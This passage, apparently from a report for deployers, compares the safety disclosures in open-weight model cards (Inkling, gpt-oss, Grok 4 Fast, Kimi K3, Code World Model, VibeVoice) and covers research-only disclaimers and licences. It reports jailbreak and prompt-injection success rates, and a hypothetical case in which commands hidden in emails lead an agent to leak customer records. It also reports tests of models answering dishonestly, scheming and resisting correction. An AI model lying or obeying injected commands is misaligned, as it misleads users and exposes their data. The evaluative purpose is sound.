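| Chakraborti and colleagues | Counts as risk documentation if it is in the risks section | Counts as evaluation if it is in the evaluation section |
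| Mamirov and colleagues | Mentioned only | Probably detailed |
| Reuel and colleagues | 1 out of 3 | 2 out of 3 |

A developer's score also depends on which topics a study covers. Anthropic scores about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas* but averages 0.51 out of 3, or 17%, in the study by Reuel and colleagues. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks. Reuel and colleagues give equal weight to subjects such as carbon emissions and content moderators' working conditions, on which Anthropic scored zero.

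The surveys also covered different documents. Chakraborti and colleagues looked for evaluations and risks only in the model card, so a developer got no credit for a detailed technical report published elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues collected technical reports, blog posts and press releases as well.

None of these figures gives the share of popular models whose developers publish an attack success rate, which is what the retailer most needs to know. The Atlas comes closest, finding that jailbreak resistance was among the topics with the largest gaps. The retailer should expect a popular model's card to mention safety, but not count on it to include a usable adversarial result.

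### What a missing result can mean

If a model card contains no adversarial test results, readers can't tell from the card alone whether the developer ran no such tests, kept the results private, or published them elsewhere.

Results published outside the release documents are the easiest to check for. OpenAI described its retraining tests of gpt-oss in a separate paper, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the methods. Governments also publish results, as AISI and CAISI did for GLM-5.2. A deployer should search evaluators' websites for the model's name before concluding that nobody has tested it.

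Unpublished test results are harder to rule out. OpenAI shared an early draft of its gpt-oss methods and results with METR and other reviewers, so outside experts can know about a test that a deployer can't yet read about. The US government also runs a voluntary safety review, but little about it is public. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). If so, a deployer can't assume that an open-weight model has been through the review when its model card reports little testing.

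The retailer should worry more about a missing test result when the developer is likely to have run the test. Suppose 100 developers each release a model, and 40 of the models would do badly on an adversarial test. Half of the developers run the test, regardless of how good their models are, and they publish 80% of the good results and 20% of the bad ones. Then 72 models have no published result, and 36 of those, or 50%, would do badly, a small increase from 40% among all the models. If all 100 developers run the test and publish at the same rates, 44 models have no published result, and 32 of those, or 73%, would do badly.

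These numbers are hypothetical, and a developer that tests its model may also fix the problems it finds. But the comparison suggests that silence about adversarial testing is a worse sign from a company known to do it than from a hobbyist, who probably did none. The retailer has no evidence in either case that the model is robust.

### Why developers disclose little

The most sympathetic reason is that testing is burdensome. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing power, development effort and disruption to deployment among the burdens that evaluations place on developers. It describes *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026), which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote and which addresses how regulators can manage risk without holding back innovation. The 2026 paper proposes that a required evaluation should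 be proportionate to its burden.

Writing up the results takes effort too. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a Hugging Face study in which respondents found the risks section the longest and hardest part of a model card to complete. This is a good excuse for an individual who releases a model in their spare time, but a weaker one for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, especially if it has already run the tests and only needs to publish the results.

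More disclosure could also make model cards worse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* discusses research on nutrition labels and privacy notices, which often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Its response is that model cards are meant for technically capable readers. Many deployers are technically capable, but a retailer that has never tested a language model is not. One clear adversarial test result would probably help that retailer more than 20 additional fields.

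Competition is another reason developers disclose little. Mamirov and colleagues point out that detailed documentation can reveal a closed developer's training methods, data sources or design choices. This is a better explanation for withholding details of training data than for withholding robustness results, because a company can publish an attack success rate without revealing how it trained the model. A high rate could still put off customers, particularly if rivals publish nothing.

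Interviews with developers support this explanation. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues spoke to ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One from a company said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said companies omit environmental information to avoid looking bad. The interviews were about social impacts rather than jailbreaks, and ten people can't represent the industry, but the same incentive applies to any test that could embarrass the developer. Reuel and colleagues suggest legally protecting developers that report in good faith, since some may fear that a published weakness will be used against them.

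Developers can also argue that publishing detailed test results would help attackers. This is a serious concern with open-weight models, because a jailbreak prompt published in a model card could keep working for as long as anyone runs that version. But withholding the results offers limited protection, since attackers can download the model and search for weaknesses in private.

The argument justifies withholding the prompts but not all of the results. A developer could publish the number of attempts, the general types of attack and the success rate without showing anyone how to carry out the attacks. Reed and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for tests about biological weapons, where developers also worry that future models will learn the answers from published questions. They suggest publishing one example with any dangerous details removed.

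## How to judge the testing claims in a model card

A test result in a model card is useful to a deployer only if the test resembles what will happen after launch. The retailer can't tell from a high refusal score, for example, whether instructions hidden in a customer's email could take control of its assistant.

To find the claims, the retailer should first search the card for words such as "jailbreak", "refusal" and "injection", because section names vary widely. Mamirov and colleagues counted 52 different names for evaluation sections alone. A match may describe training rather than testing. Xiaomi's card for *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, for example, lists safety, along with mathematics, among the subjects for which the company trained specialised "teacher" models, but this gives no evidence of how the model behaves.

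### Eight questions to ask about each claim

1. Which behaviour did the testers examine? "Safe" could mean that the model refuses plainly harmful requests or that it ignores planted instructions.
2. Which version did they test? A late draft or a compressed copy may behave differently from the file the retailer downloads.
3. Which safeguards were on? If the developer's filters stopped the attacks, a firm that runs the weights without those filters won't get the same result.
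4. Who ran the test, and did they have a reason to want a good score?
5. How many attempts did the testers make, and how much skill and time did they put in?
6. How did they decide whether an attack had succeeded?
7. What was the result? "Low risk" is a conclusion, and the retailer needs the number behind it.
8. What did the testers leave out, and could it change the conclusion?

If a claim concerns a behaviour that doesn't matter to the retailer, it can skip the remaining questions.

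The number of attempts matters most when a developer reports a perfect score. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a rate of 6%, while zero in 1,000 suggests a rate below 0.3%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried.

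An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts each test allows. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight coding model, Meta gave each model ten attempts at every hacking challenge and counted one success as a pass, because real attackers can try more than once. The retailer should check whether a card's attack success rate counts single or repeated attempts, since a persistent customer can still succeed when the rate per attempt is low.

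Meta's report also shows how much a score can depend on the judging. Meta tested Code World Model on MASK, a set of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it knows. The model scored 44.8% for honesty when the judge, itself a language model, was given only the final answers. The score rose to 55.5% when the judge was also given the model's reasoning, because the model often revealed what it knew there and then left it out of the answer. A retailer that hides the reasoning from its customers should go by the lower figure. Meta also counted refusals to answer as honest.

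### Four release documents compared

This table applies the eight questions to four models. The gpt-oss column covers OpenAI's summary page, which readers see before they open the full model card. That page and the Grok 4 Fast card date from August and September 2025, so they show how the two companies disclosed testing at that time.

| Question | Inkling | gpt-oss-120b (summary page) | Grok 4 Fast | Kimi K3 |
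|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Harmful requests, attacks on refusals, treatment of vulnerable users, dangerous knowledge, sabotage | Dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and hacking | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, hijacking, lying, bias, dangerous knowledge | Capability only |
| Version | Near-maximum reasoning effort; weight format not stated | The released model and a version retrained for harm | A "near-final" draft | Maximum reasoning effort |
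| Safeguards | Not stated for the published scores | Retraining meant to defeat them | Safety instruction on; use of input filters unclear | Not stated |
| Testers | The company and outside organisations | OpenAI, with review by its own advisory group | xAI | Moonshot AI, plus scores from outside leaderboards |
| Attempts and effort | Not stated | Attempts not stated; retraining used OpenAI's own tools | Not stated for attacks | No safety test |
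| Judging | Not stated | Comparison with OpenAI's risk thresholds | Not stated for attacks | No safety test |
| Result | 78.0% on FORTRESS Adversarial, 98.6% on StrongREJECT | Below the "High" threshold | Jailbreaks worked 0–1% of the time, hijacking 0–3% | No safety result |
| Main omission | Outside testers' figures | Attack success rates | Results without the safety instruction | All safety testing |

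None of the four gives the number of attempts behind an attack result. A retailer that required a complete answer to every question would have to reject all of them, so it has to decide which gaps it can fill with its own tests.

### Inkling and the weakness its developer names

The most useful safety statement in Inkling's card is Thinking Machines Lab's admission that attacks using role-play or indirect wording sometimes work. The company recommends adding a separate filter, such as Llama Guard, especially in consumer products. The retailer now knows which attacks to try first and which safeguard to add.

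The retailer can't tell how often "occasionally" is. The company describes the weakness as "consistent with what you would see from any open-weight model", but that is hard to accept because, in the company's own results, Inkling's score on FORTRESS Adversarial was more than twice DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A retailer that accepted the description would see no safety reason to choose one model over the other.

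The table also shows why a model's adversarial score should be read alongside its benign score. Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, scored 96.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS but only 55.1% on the benign part, where Inkling scored 95.9%. Questions about late parcels are probably less likely to trigger a refusal than the benign prompts in a safety test, but a retailer that looked only at the adversarial score could choose an assistant that refuses legitimate customers' requests.

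Thinking Machines Lab publishes the weights in a full format that needs at least 2 TB of graphics memory and a compressed format that needs at least 600 GB, but the card doesn't specify which one the safety scores come from. A firm with limited hardware would choose the compressed format and should repeat a sample of the safety tests on it.

Some of the missing information is in a separate post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. There Thinking Machines Lab names the outside testers and their subjects:

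- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tested dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

The post gives no figures from any of the testers, but reports that, where relevant, they did not find Inkling's safeguards "meaningfully weaker" than those of existing open-weight models. That supports releasing the model, since attackers already had alternatives, but only weakly supports deploying it, because those safeguards may not be good enough for an assistant with access to order records. The retailer can still search the named testers' websites for results.

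### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

To find out what a skilled attacker could turn gpt-oss-120b into, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, once in biology and chemistry and once in hacking, and measured what each version could do. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached "High", a level of dangerous capability in the company's risk framework. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version without any retraining.

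Reporting only whether a model reached a threshold hides how close its capabilities are to those of other dangerous systems. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. This is consistent with the conclusion about the threshold, but a reader who saw only "did not reach High" might imagine a larger gap.

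Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test on Inkling. Such tests help developers decide whether to release a model, but the retailer still needs jailbreak and hijacking results. The summary page has none, so the retailer would have to look for them in the full card.

OpenAI leaves further safety decisions to the firms that use the model. Conclusions about catastrophic misuse don't show that the retailer's assistant is ready for customers.

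### Grok 4 Fast and the effect of a safety instruction

Grok 4 Fast's card has the clearest numbers of the four. xAI reports that the model's rate of complying with harmful requests in its main refusal test was zero to two decimal places. With jailbreaks added, the rate was still zero when the model reasoned before answering, and at most 1% when it didn't. On AgentDojo, a test in which malicious tools or users try to divert an agent from its task, attacks succeeded 0% of the time with reasoning and 3% without. A retailer that switched reasoning off to get faster replies should use the 3% figure to judge its risk from such attacks.

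These results depend on the safety instruction that xAI inserts before every conversation. The company writes that including its refusal policy in that instruction "greatly reduces" harmful answers and that a warning about jailbreaks also helps. It doesn't publish the rates without them, so readers can't tell how much of the robustness comes from the model's training. This matters little to a firm that uses xAI's service, but would be very important to one that downloaded an open-weight model whose developer reported results the same way.

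The card's results for agents are also incomplete. AgentHarm can be run with or without jailbreaks, but xAI reports only the results without jailbreaks, which were 8% with reasoning on and 10% with it off. The missing results matter more, because an attacker would presumably use a jailbreak.

The card contradicts itself on honesty. xAI writes in one paragraph that it has added an honesty instruction to Grok 4 Fast, and in a later one that the deployed instructions don't include one. The reported rate of dishonest answers on MASK was 47% with reasoning and 63% without. Adding a few sentences telling the model to answer truthfully reduced these rates to 21% and 54%.

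A deployer can copy that change with little effort. Meta saw a similar effect with Code World Model, whose honesty score rose from about 45% to 57% when Meta instructed it to state what it knew and discuss any conflict before answering. Meta says it didn't check whether the longer instructions made the model worse at other tasks, so the retailer should rerun its ordinary customer requests after making the change.

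### Kimi K3, a top-ranked model with no safety results in its card

Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the first open model to lead WebDev Arena, which ranks models on web development, with 1,678 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,634. If those ratings follow the Elo formula used in chess, Kimi K3 should win about 56% of direct comparisons with Claude Fable 5.

The card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has a results table with 45 rows, none of which measures safety. Refusals appear only in a footnote about one of the company's own coding tests, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot AI reports that Claude Fable 5 refused or triggered a fallback on 14 of 80 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten and GPT-5.5 refused three, but it gives no count for Kimi K3. In the footnote, a refusal is a reason a rival's score might be too low, although a deployer might well prefer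 a model that refuses some of those tasks.

The card links to a longer report, and Moonshot AI promised in its launch post that a technical report would give more detail on evaluations. The retailer should check there before concluding that the company did no safety testing. It won't learn more from the version on NVIDIA's platform, where NVIDIA (2026) repeats ten of the capability scores, marks the testing data and its properties "Undisclosed", and makes users responsible for adding guardrails.

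Two governments have filled part of the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) answers most of the eight questions for a single subject. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome. They also gave it ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the network attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

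The institutes also report limits on these results. The simulated network had no defenders. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison with those models doesn't show which models would refuse in normal use. They describe the work as preliminary, and they first published it four days before the deadline Moonshot AI had set for releasing the weights. For the retailer, the main limitation is that the assessment tests what Kimi K3 can do to other people's computers, not whether a customer could hijack an assistant built on it.

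The self-published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covers jailbreaks, and its design shows why the configuration matters. Agarwal tested the model on Moonshot AI's service with reasoning and the company's filter on, and tested the official weights on another host with both off. This is a realistic comparison of two products a firm might use, but because reasoning and the filter changed together, we can't tell from the results how much the filter contributed.

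### How an exclusion changed the meaning of Meta's conclusion

Meta justified releasing the weights of Code World Model by testing it against three existing open-weight models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model generally did no better than the best of them on dangerous tasks, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

The comparison excluded malicious fine-tuning, the kind of retraining that OpenAI had tried on gpt-oss. Meta explained that it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption doesn't fit an open-weight release, because one expert could retrain the model and publish the result for people with no expertise to download.

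Meta's own observations suggest that leaving out malicious fine-tuning could have affected the scores. In some hacking challenges, models described in general terms how to solve the problem but didn't attempt it, which Meta thought might be an effect of safety training. Meta acknowledged that a more comprehensive evaluation would have included malicious fine-tuning to get past this.

On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, Code World Model solved 10 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11, the most of the four models compared. Suppose retraining allowed Code World Model to solve four more and gpt-oss-120b to solve one more. Code World Model would then lead 14 to 12, and Meta could no longer use this test to argue that a model at least as capable was already available.

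Retraining could also have strengthened Meta's case. Meta noticed this evasive behaviour in gpt-oss-120b in particular, so that model might have improved more than Code World Model. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines on Hack The Box, a training platform for security testers, even though Meta told them what kinds of flaws to look for and helped them past steps they had failed. Code World Model is also fairly small. Meta's decision to release it was probably reasonable, but its published conclusion was too broad. The evidence supports only the claim that, without retraining, Code World Model is no more dangerous than the best open models of its time.

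Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) first published the report in September 2025, about seven weeks after OpenAI announced its own retraining tests. The copy dated May 2026 still lists malicious fine-tuning as future work. Meta repeats the conclusion about risk on the model's Hugging Face page and refers readers to the report for details, so a deployer has to open the report to learn what the conclusion assumes.

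Meta also withheld the results of its tests for whether the model resisted correction or sought power. It reported no "concerning findings" but said the research was too immature for meaningful interpretation. If Meta couldn't interpret the results, its statement that they were not concerning gives a deployer no useful evidence. Loss of control has since become one of the three risks that Meta evaluates in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, along with chemical and biological risks and cybersecurity.

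CAISI handled a similar limitation better in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Directly below its main findings on safeguards, CAISI states that it measured resistance only to jailbreaks written as prompts, and that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards whatever the score. Even people who read only the summary learn what the result doesn't cover.

### Turning a vague warning into a usable disclosure

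"This model may produce harmful content" is true of practically every language model. It can't help the retailer choose between two models, decide which filter to buy or set up a test. A developer that had tested its model could replace the sentence with something like this, in which all the details are invented:

> In June 2026 an outside firm tested version 1.2 of the downloadable weights as a customer-service agent, with our recommended instructions and no filters. The testers hid commands in 400 emails and gave the agent up to five chances to obey each one. It looked up another customer's record in 36 cases (9%), according to the log of its database requests. Commands disguised as messages from a manager worked best. We did not test languages other than English.

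The retailer can act on nearly every part of this. It can check that it has version 1.2 and use the same instructions. It can filter or flag emails that claim to come from a manager. If it has Spanish-speaking customers, it knows it has to run its own tests in Spanish. It can also trust the count more than usual, because the testers based it on what the agent did in the database, not on a judge's opinion of the agent's reply.

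The number of emails also helps the retailer judge how precise the result is. Suppose the retailer requires a model to resist at least 90% of attacks. This model resisted 91%, but with 400 emails the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the true figure could be 88%. The retailer might ask for a larger test, or accept the model and require an employee to approve any request for another customer's record.

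This disclosure identifies a weak model, though it contains no text that an attacker could copy. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) raises this problem for models that can generate child sexual abuse material, because a card that helps careful firms find well-protected models also helps offenders find unprotected ones. The objection is strongest when an offender wants to run the model himself and can choose any model. Someone attacking the retailer's assistant can't choose its model, so the retailer gains more than the attacker from knowing the weakness.

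### Which fields of a safety card would change a decision

Sungwon Chae and colleagues propose a standard form for safety disclosures in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Their "safety card" runs to several pages and would accompany an open-weight model. It covers the model's identity and intended uses, the other models that influenced it, its safety training, its behavior under misuse, known failures and gaps, and what anyone who modifies it should test again.

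The retailer can judge each field by asking whether two different answers would lead it to act differently. Most fields that pass this test are in the sections on misuse and gaps.

| Field in the template | An answer that would matter | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Response to direct, indirect, role-play and gradually escalating requests | Refuses 95% of direct requests but 60% of role-play ones | Add a filter for incoming messages |
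| Jailbreak test set, success rate and most effective method | 30% success, mostly through encoded text | Block encoded text or choose another model |
| Use with tools | Not evaluated | Launch without the power to issue refunds |
| Safety across languages | Not systematically tested | Test in its customers' languages |
| Notice for modified versions | The card describes the original model, not this fine-tuned copy | Disregard the scores and test again |

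The parameter count affects what hardware the retailer needs, but the computing power used in training or the method for merging two models would rarely affect its choice. These fields may still matter to a regulator or researcher.

Chae and colleagues would probably disagree with this ranking. Their template makes safety benchmarks optional but strongly recommends disclosing a model's "heritage", the earlier models whose outputs or judgments shaped it. They argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which systems influenced it. Heritage could give the retailer ideas for tests, since a model trained on another's answers may share its blind spots.

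A model's ancestry can mislead, though, when it is used as a substitute for test results. Inkling's final training phase used data generated by Kimi K2.5, which scored 54.1% on FORTRESS Adversarial. Inkling itself scored 78.0%, so a retailer that judged it by that ancestry would have expected a much weaker model. Kimi K2.5 was one of several influences on Inkling, but a developer can rarely measure the size of each, so the template makes the estimate optional.

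The misuse section also relies heavily on tick-boxes. A developer can tick "Resists role-play jailbreaks" after trying three prompts, and that tick would be no more informative than the warnings Chae and colleagues criticise. The template asks for the size of the test set, the judge and the date, so a tick backed by little testing is easier to spot if the developer fills in those fields.

It has no field for the filters and instructions active during a test, or for the number of attempts per prompt. Its list of attacks includes users telling the model to ignore its instructions, but not commands hidden in an email or document, which are the greater danger for an assistant that reads customers' mail. A retailer that can get a developer to answer only a few questions should ask for the jailbreak success rate and those three details.

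## What a research-release disclaimer means for a deployer

Some developers describe a model as for research only. The retailer could read this as a legal ban, a safety warning or a formality. To find out which, the retailer has to separate what the developer wrote about testing from what the licence allows.

Salesforce, which sells business software, has a standard research-release disclaimer that begins, "This release is for research purposes only in support of an academic paper." Salesforce adds that its models, datasets and code are "not specifically designed or evaluated for all downstream purposes". It strongly recommends that users evaluate the model and address any concerns about accuracy, safety and fairness before deploying it. It also reminds them to follow the law and take care with high-risk uses, and refers them to two of its use policies.

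The text is ambiguous, because Salesforce first limits the release to research and then advises people on how to prepare it for deployment.

### Four statements to separate

| Statement | Salesforce's wording | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer didn't evaluate the model for your use | "not specifically designed or evaluated for all downstream purposes" | Find out what the developer did evaluate, and treat everything else as untested |
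| You shouldn't use the model commercially | "for research purposes only" | Read the licence to see whether this is a condition or only advice |
| You must test the model yourself | Recommends evaluation before deployment | Add the cost of testing to the cost of the model before choosing it |
| The developer accepts no liability | Absent from the disclaimer, but standard in open licences | Assume the developer won't pay for failures, and ask a lawyer or insurer who would |

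The first statement is true of every model, so it is as uninformative as a warning that a model may produce harmful content. "We ran no adversarial tests" would be much more useful.

The developer may have made the second statement for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. It may not want to support a product, or it may be unsure about its rights to the training data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* warns that people with rights over that data can make claims even if the model has a permissive licence. The retailer should ask the developer for its reason, because the retailer's own tests could resolve a doubt about safety but not one about data rights.

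If the retailer can't do the testing that the third statement calls for, or pay someone who can, it should choose a model with better evidence.

The fourth statement is usually in the licence. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two common open-source licences, both supply the material "as is" and disclaim liability. Liability law determines whether that defeats a claim for damages.

### When a release counts as research

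Partnership on AI's deployment guidance covers four release types, which are open access, restricted access, closed development and research release. It defines a research release as one that a developer makes "in a restricted manner" to demonstrate research concepts, techniques, demos or fine-tuned versions of existing models. These releases are meant to share knowledge that others can build on, and the category excludes small individual projects. Partnership on AI contrasts research releases with production models intended for real-world deployment.

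It offers developers three questions, and a yes to any of them points towards a research release:

- Is the purpose to show research work, such as a demo?
- Would a company have to do a lot more work on the model before using it commercially?
- Is the model less capable and less robust than commercial alternatives?

The second question is too broad to separate research models from products. Thinking Machines Lab designed Inkling for people building applications, yet it tells them to run their own evaluations and add safeguards, which would probably be a lot of work for a small retailer. The third question is the most useful for a deployer, but only someone who has tested the model's robustness can answer it.

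A research model that anyone can download also fits Partnership on AI's definition of open access. Under the group's guidance, developers should evaluate the safety of openly released models before release, even those with a narrow purpose, and publish their methods, results and gaps. A developer that publishes weights with a research label therefore has a weak case for skipping this work. The guidance is voluntary, though, so the retailer can't assume that the developer followed it.

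### The same disclaimer under two licences

In one Salesforce repository, the model card contains only the disclaimer and the Apache 2.0 licence. The same disclaimer accompanies a model under CC-BY-NC-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. In *Update README.md*, joyousprince added the disclaimer at about line 450 of that model's existing card.

| Use of the model | Fits "research purposes only"? | Apache 2.0 | CC-BY-NC-4.0 |
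|---|---|---|---|
| A university studies it for a paper | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| A charity runs it as a free public helpline | No | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| The retailer uses it to serve customers | No | Allowed | Needs separate permission |

If the licence is CC-BY-NC, the retailer has no need for testing, since good results wouldn't give it the right to use the model. Under Apache it can legally go ahead, but the developer has warned that nobody may have checked the model for this purpose. The charity could deploy the model to vulnerable callers without breaking either licence, since "non-commercial" doesn't mean "research only".

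The Apache licence allows the business use that Salesforce discourages, because it gives everyone broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the material. Salesforce's disclaimer is not part of that licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the out-of-scope uses listed in model cards are not legally binding, and a general statement about research purposes is probably no more binding.

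A firm also has to check the licence for the model's weights, which may differ from the code's licence. *Open Source TTS and Audio Models* (invideo, 2026) gives the example of MMAudio V2, a model that creates sound for video. Its code has an MIT licence, but its weights are CC-BY-NC-4.0, so a firm that checked only the code's licence could wrongly conclude that commercial use was allowed.

### Why a separate use policy may not bind

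Salesforce refers readers to its use policies "for further guidance", which suggests that the policies are advice. Other developers present theirs as contracts. Thinking Machines Lab states in its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) that anyone who accesses, downloads or uses its models agrees to be bound by the policy. The company published the policy the same day it released Inkling under Apache 2.0.

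Chae and colleagues, who surveyed 500 model cards, give four reasons to doubt that such a policy is enforceable:

- An open-source licence is a one-sided grant, which needs nobody's agreement, but a policy that adds restrictions generally needs the user's consent. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
- Many cards don't mention the policy, so users may never have had notice of it.
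- The policy conflicts with the licence. Apache 2.0 already sets out the conditions for redistribution, and the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't allow them to exclude fields of use.
- The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with it.

The last reason, that violations are hard to detect, is weaker than the others because a developer could still learn of one from a news report or a lawsuit. The others are legal arguments that courts in some places may not accept. A developer can avoid much of the problem by writing its restrictions into the licence, as Meta does with Llama. Of the 500 models in the survey, 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions and 61.4% had permissive licences.

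Inkling's users disagree about which document prevails. In a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, *Apache-2.0 license clarification*, one user argues that the policy applies to the weights and must accompany any fine-tuned version. The user asks Thinking Machines Lab to make this explicit or drop the Apache label. xlr8harder, who runs an independent copy of the model, argues that the policy isn't part of the licence and that people who download the copy don't have to accept it. xlr8harder adds that this doesn't affect any separate agreement someone has made with Thinking Machines Lab.

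Most of the policy bans things the retailer would never do, such as fraud and harassment, so the retailer doesn't need to settle this argument for those terms. But Thinking Machines Lab also forbids automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including financial ones, and this could cover an assistant that refuses refunds without human review. The retailer could have an employee review refusals or ask for an exception, since the policy allows for other arrangements in writing. The policy also requires deployers to tell end users about known material limitations or risks.

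### Microsoft's VibeVoice

VibeVoice is a speech model that Microsoft released for research on 25 August 2025 and later partly withdrew after people misused it. It turns a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and it can clone a voice from a recording. Microsoft advertises "Open-Source Frontier Voice AI" at the top of the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025). Near the bottom, the company recommends against commercial or real-world use "without further testing and development" and says the model is intended for research and development only.

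Ecosyste.ms' *microsoft/VibeVoice*, an outside record of the repository from the day of release, lists an MIT licence. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. However, Microsoft's model card listed uses for which the release was "not intended or licensed", including cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, passing off generated audio as genuine, and live voice conversion on phone calls. The list appears in Jinstudio's *VibeVoice*, a copy of the card, and in another copy that still describes the larger model as available, so Microsoft probably wrote it before the withdrawal. The MIT licence excludes none of these uses, although the law may forbid many of them.

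On 5 September, 11 days after the release, Microsoft announced that it had found "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It removed the text-to-speech code from GitHub. It didn't describe the misuse or say how many cases there were, so we can't tell whether a business, a hobbyist or a fraudster was responsible. In another version of the notice, preserved in a copy of the repository, Microsoft wrote that it had disabled the repository until it was confident that out-of-scope use was no longer possible. It had no way to prevent such use of copies people had already downloaded.

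The withdrawal was also incomplete on Microsoft's own pages. The Hugging Face repository for the smaller speech model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still offered 5.41 GB of weights in August 2026. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on the same site listed that model in July 2026, with about 35,100 downloads, but didn't list the larger 7B model. According to invideo, the 7B model's official page returned an access error, and Microsoft hasn't published a detailed explanation for removing the model.

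Both models remained usable because other people had saved what Microsoft removed. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* combines code that volunteers had restored with the larger model's weights, which another user had uploaded the day before Microsoft removed them. Microsoft had also deleted its language model WizardLM 2 in 2024, within hours of release, because it had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already re-uploaded that model.

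Microsoft took a more practical approach with a real-time version of VibeVoice in December 2025. It supplied ready-made voices and asked anyone who wanted a different one to contact the team, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. AEmotion Studio notes that Microsoft didn't publish the component needed to create new voices. This makes impersonation harder even for someone who never reads the model card, though a skilled person might get around it.

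Suppose the retailer wants VibeVoice to read its assistant's answers over the phone. The MIT licence allows this, and the retailer isn't trying to impersonate anyone. Its main problem would be that the model isn't a finished product. In early instructions preserved on Replicate's paid hosting page, *microsoft/vibevoice*, the developers explain that they did no further training after the initial stage and warn that background music may appear when a text includes words such as "Welcome to" or "Hello". A phone greeting would probably start with one of these. The developers call the music an "easter egg", but the retailer would have to find a way to stop it before launch.

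### How warnings travel with copies

Replicate, AEmotion Studio and Jinstudio all kept VibeVoice's research-only warning in their copies, as did vibevoice, an account that republished the larger model in an easier-to-use format. People who copy a whole model card include the warning automatically.

News of the misuse spread less widely than the disclaimer. Replicate's page has no updates after August 2025, so a customer who pays about $0.10 a run learns that the model is for research but not that Microsoft later withdrew the code. The warning also came too late for anyone who downloaded the CC-BY-NC model before joyousprince added the disclaimer to its card.

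Some safety claims copied from the original model card may no longer be true. Microsoft's card describes three safeguards: an audible AI disclosure in every audio file, an inaudible watermark, and logs of people's requests. AEmotion Studio claims that all three are built into the weights and preserved in its copy. The logs can't be, because weights alone don't record or send requests. The disclosure and watermark may depend on the code that runs the model, and volunteers have since restored that code and can change it. A deployer should generate a file and check for both.

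Inkling's warnings suffered more, because hosts wrote their own descriptions of the model.

| Page about Inkling | General advice to test and add safeguards | Weakness to role-play and indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's card | Given in full | Described, with a recommended filter |
| NVIDIA's hosted page | Shortened | Omitted, with a link to the card |
| xlr8harder's copy | Omitted, with a reference to the card | Omitted, with a reference to the card |
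| Cloudflare's hosted page | Omitted, with a "more information" link | Omitted |

NVIDIA's selected benchmark scores omit Inkling's 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, the one weakness that would show the retailer what to test first. They include its 98.6% on StrongREJECT, where the open models in the developer's comparison were almost tied. A reader who doesn't follow the link would get a better impression of Inkling's robustness than the developer's own card gives. NVIDIA also describes the model as "ready for commercial or non-commercial use", which the retailer could mistake for a safety assessment.

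The use policy is even easier to miss. Dell's catalogue reproduces the developer's card, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-NVFP4*, with a link to the policy at the top. NVIDIA lists the policy only among its references and applies its own agreement to use of the model. So the retailer could accept NVIDIA's terms without learning that Thinking Machines Lab wants deployers to warn their users about known risks.

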